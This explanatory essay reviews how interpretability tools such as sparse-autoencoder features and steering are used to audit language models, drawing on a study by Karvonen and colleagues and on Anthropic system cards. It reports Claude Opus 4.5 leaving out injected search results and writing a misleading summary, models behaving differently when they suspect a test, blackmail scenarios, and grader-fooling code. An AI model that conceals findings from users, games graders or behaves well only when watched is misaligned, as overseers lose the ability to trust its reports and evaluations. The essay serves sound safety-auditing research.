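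The same kind of hint could help or mislead. In one case where it helped, Gemma explained `*&a5`, an odd expression in a piece of code, as a trick to stop the compiler from optimising, when it was actually a by-product of the program that had generated the code. Preventing optimisation came up repeatedly in the autoencoder's descriptions, and the code's origin did not come up at all. The agent inferred that Gemma had memorised a wrong association and would repeat it without the surrounding code. It raised its probability for that prediction from 0.25 to 0.72, and the prediction was correct.

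In another conversation, a user asked what kinds of goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. The autoencoder's descriptions concerned famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the agent using them thought Gemma had picked a celebrity. In fact, Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool in its instructions, and the behaviour disappeared when that setting changed. The agent with only the transcript had noticed that the name appeared only in that setting.

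Karvonen and colleagues point out that tools for reporting what a model represents can succeed in auditing games because a planted behaviour often shows up as content unrelated to the conversation, such as reward-model errors in an answer about wedding rings. When nobody planted the behaviour, its cause is usually something in the prompt, so these tools mostly repeat what the agent has already read.

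### Suggesting causes instead of testing them

In CHIVE's test, the agent judges whether a given hypothesis is true. Defenders of these tools, including Peng and colleagues in the case of SAEs, often say the tools are better for suggesting hypotheses that people can test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested why a Claude model behaved oddly. They described each behaviour to two older models, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, and asked for five guesses at the cause without revealing the published one. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60 percent of attempts.

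Four cases is a small sample, and the researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, so they may have unintentionally given hints. Still, anyone who credits a tool with discovering a cause should first check whether a model can guess it without the tool. The result has less bearing on Peng and colleagues' main example, a search for patterns in a large collection of headlines. Karvonen and colleagues accept that scanning many transcripts for something unusual is a different use, which their test doesn't cover.

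### What the result leaves open

The agents could read activations but not change them. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and ablation because an agent that intervenes on the target comes close to running the experiment whose outcome it is supposed to predict. Their finding therefore concerns agents that infer causes from active features, and it isn't evidence against ablating features to test whether they drive a bias.

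Most of the behaviours were also fairly simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a short story. All occurred in at least 30 percent of responses, and the filters favoured causes that a single edit could isolate. In a post accompanying the study, Karvonen and colleagues suggest that more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer internal representations. They add that investigators can concentrate on cases where a tool's output is unusually specific, whereas the study's test averages over all cases. These objections are reasonable, but nobody has yet shown that the tools do better on harder behaviour with a known cause.

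In practice, an auditor who can run the target doesn't need to predict the effect of an edit. A complete CHIVE investigation costs about two dollars, excluding the cost of running the target. Predicting edits is a stand-in for questions that no clean experiment can answer, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test and didn't say so. The researchers still consider the tools valuable for such questions because they provide evidence about internal states that no other method can obtain. They conclude that their results don't establish whether this use is valid, and that causal claims based on the tools' outputs are only suggestive.

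Three of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which uses these tools in its system cards, the reports that developers publish on a new model's abilities and safety tests. The researchers note that most case studies in these reports don't cover what a reader could have concluded from the transcript alone.

### The search results that Opus 4.5 left out

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 uses SAE features to investigate a false summary. In a test, an early version of the model searched the web for news about interpretability research. An auditing agent had invented the results, which reported that Anthropic had shut down its interpretability team during a scandal. Opus had been told in its instructions that the user would not see the search results. It ignored the results and wrote an upbeat summary from what it already knew.

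The transcript shows that Opus withheld what it had found and misled the user, but not why. Anthropic suspected a side effect of training against prompt injections, which are instructions or false information that an attacker hides in a web page or file to manipulate the model. Its researchers examined the conversation with an SAE of about 3 million features. A feature for prompt injections was active on the search results, and one for ignoring prompt injections was active just before and during the answer. Features for "holding back one's true thoughts" and "fake explanations" were also active. The researchers concluded that Opus had recognised the results as an injection and that it represented its silence as concealment.

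The first conclusion is better supported, partly because Anthropic also reached it without features. When the researchers had Opus continue the conversation as the user, the imagined user said that the search results were fake and part of a test. Opus also wrote 30 analyses of the transcript, and in 12 of them it mentioned that the answer could count as uncooperative or deceptive.

The second conclusion is harder to defend, because features related to deception can be active when nobody is deceiving anyone. The same system card describes a feature for fraud and deception that was active when Opus played a character to help a user practise for a call-centre job. Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus represented even this role-play as deceptive, but the feature may simply respond to pretending.

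Anthropic reports no intervention on any of these features. An auditor could suppress the feature for ignoring injections and see whether Opus then mentions the scandal. An even simpler test would be to edit the prompt to include invented good news about Anthropic. If Opus left that out too, suspicion of the results would be a better explanation than a wish to hide embarrassing facts.

Features helped Anthropic look beyond one conversation. The researchers monitored the same features in a random sample of training transcripts and found the pattern again. In one transcript, Opus silently ignored an injected instruction to write in capital letters. A text search can't find what a model leaves out, so features may be useful for collecting such cases, though Anthropic doesn't compare this method with having a language model read the transcripts.

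### Panic features in Opus 4.6

The transcript is more informative in the second case. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes "answer thrashing", in which the model alternates between two answers during training. In one example, Opus repeatedly calculated that the area of a triangle was 24 and then wrote 48. It wrote that it kept giving 48 by accident, switched to capital letters, and wrote that a demon had possessed it, before giving 48 as its final answer.

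The researchers found that features for panic and anxiety, admitting one's own errors, and frustration were active in episodes like this. A reader of the transcript would have expected all of these, because Opus expresses them in words. The panic feature was also active in many long stretches of reasoning with no sign of distress. It may detect a state that the text doesn't express, or it may respond to something else about long reasoning. Steering the feature could help distinguish these possibilities, but Anthropic reports no such experiment.

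The evidence about the cause is better. Training had mistakenly rewarded 48 as the right answer to this problem, which suggests that Opus had memorised it. Anthropic traced the wrong answer back to a "say 48" feature using an attribution graph, which estimates how strongly features affect one another and the output. The feature was already active while Opus was reading the problem, before it had calculated anything. Unlike a list of active features, the graph estimates the feature's effect on the answer, though ablating the feature would have tested that effect directly.

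Even here, a model could have guessed the cause. Karvonen and colleagues described four behaviours to older models, including answer thrashing. Opus 4.1 first guessed that a memorised wrong answer caused the thrashing in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in six.

### Suppressing the suspicion of being tested

Anthropic has intervened on a model's internal awareness that it is in a test. Transcripts reveal this awareness only when the model writes about it, for example by saying that a scenario looks artificial. Editing the prompt is also of limited use, because removing every hint of a test would change the scenario in many other ways.

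Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, a news article, reports that features for ideas such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during that model's training. These features were active on a series of emails researchers wrote to tempt the model into blackmail. When Anthropic suppressed the features, the model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* covers the effects in scenarios designed to tempt the model and in longer conversations with an auditor.

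In Opus 4.6, Anthropic suppressed several directions related to testing. It derived the most effective one by comparing the model's activations on a prompt about an AI undergoing a test with those on a prompt about an AI having a conversation. This is a concept direction like those Karvonen and Marks used to reduce hiring bias, not an SAE feature. In automated audits, suppressing it caused a moderate increase in misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with users' harmful requests and with harmful system prompts. Suppressing random directions had a much smaller effect, which makes the experiment far better evidence of a causal role than a list of active features could be.

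In three other tests, including the one for blackmail, misbehaviour stayed near zero whichever direction Anthropic suppressed. That is only partly reassuring, because the suppression was incomplete. Opus had almost stopped mentioning that it was being tested, but an activation oracle still found signs of unspoken awareness in a fairly large share of the blackmail transcripts. If the oracle is right, the experiment doesn't show how Opus would behave if it fully believed the situation was real.
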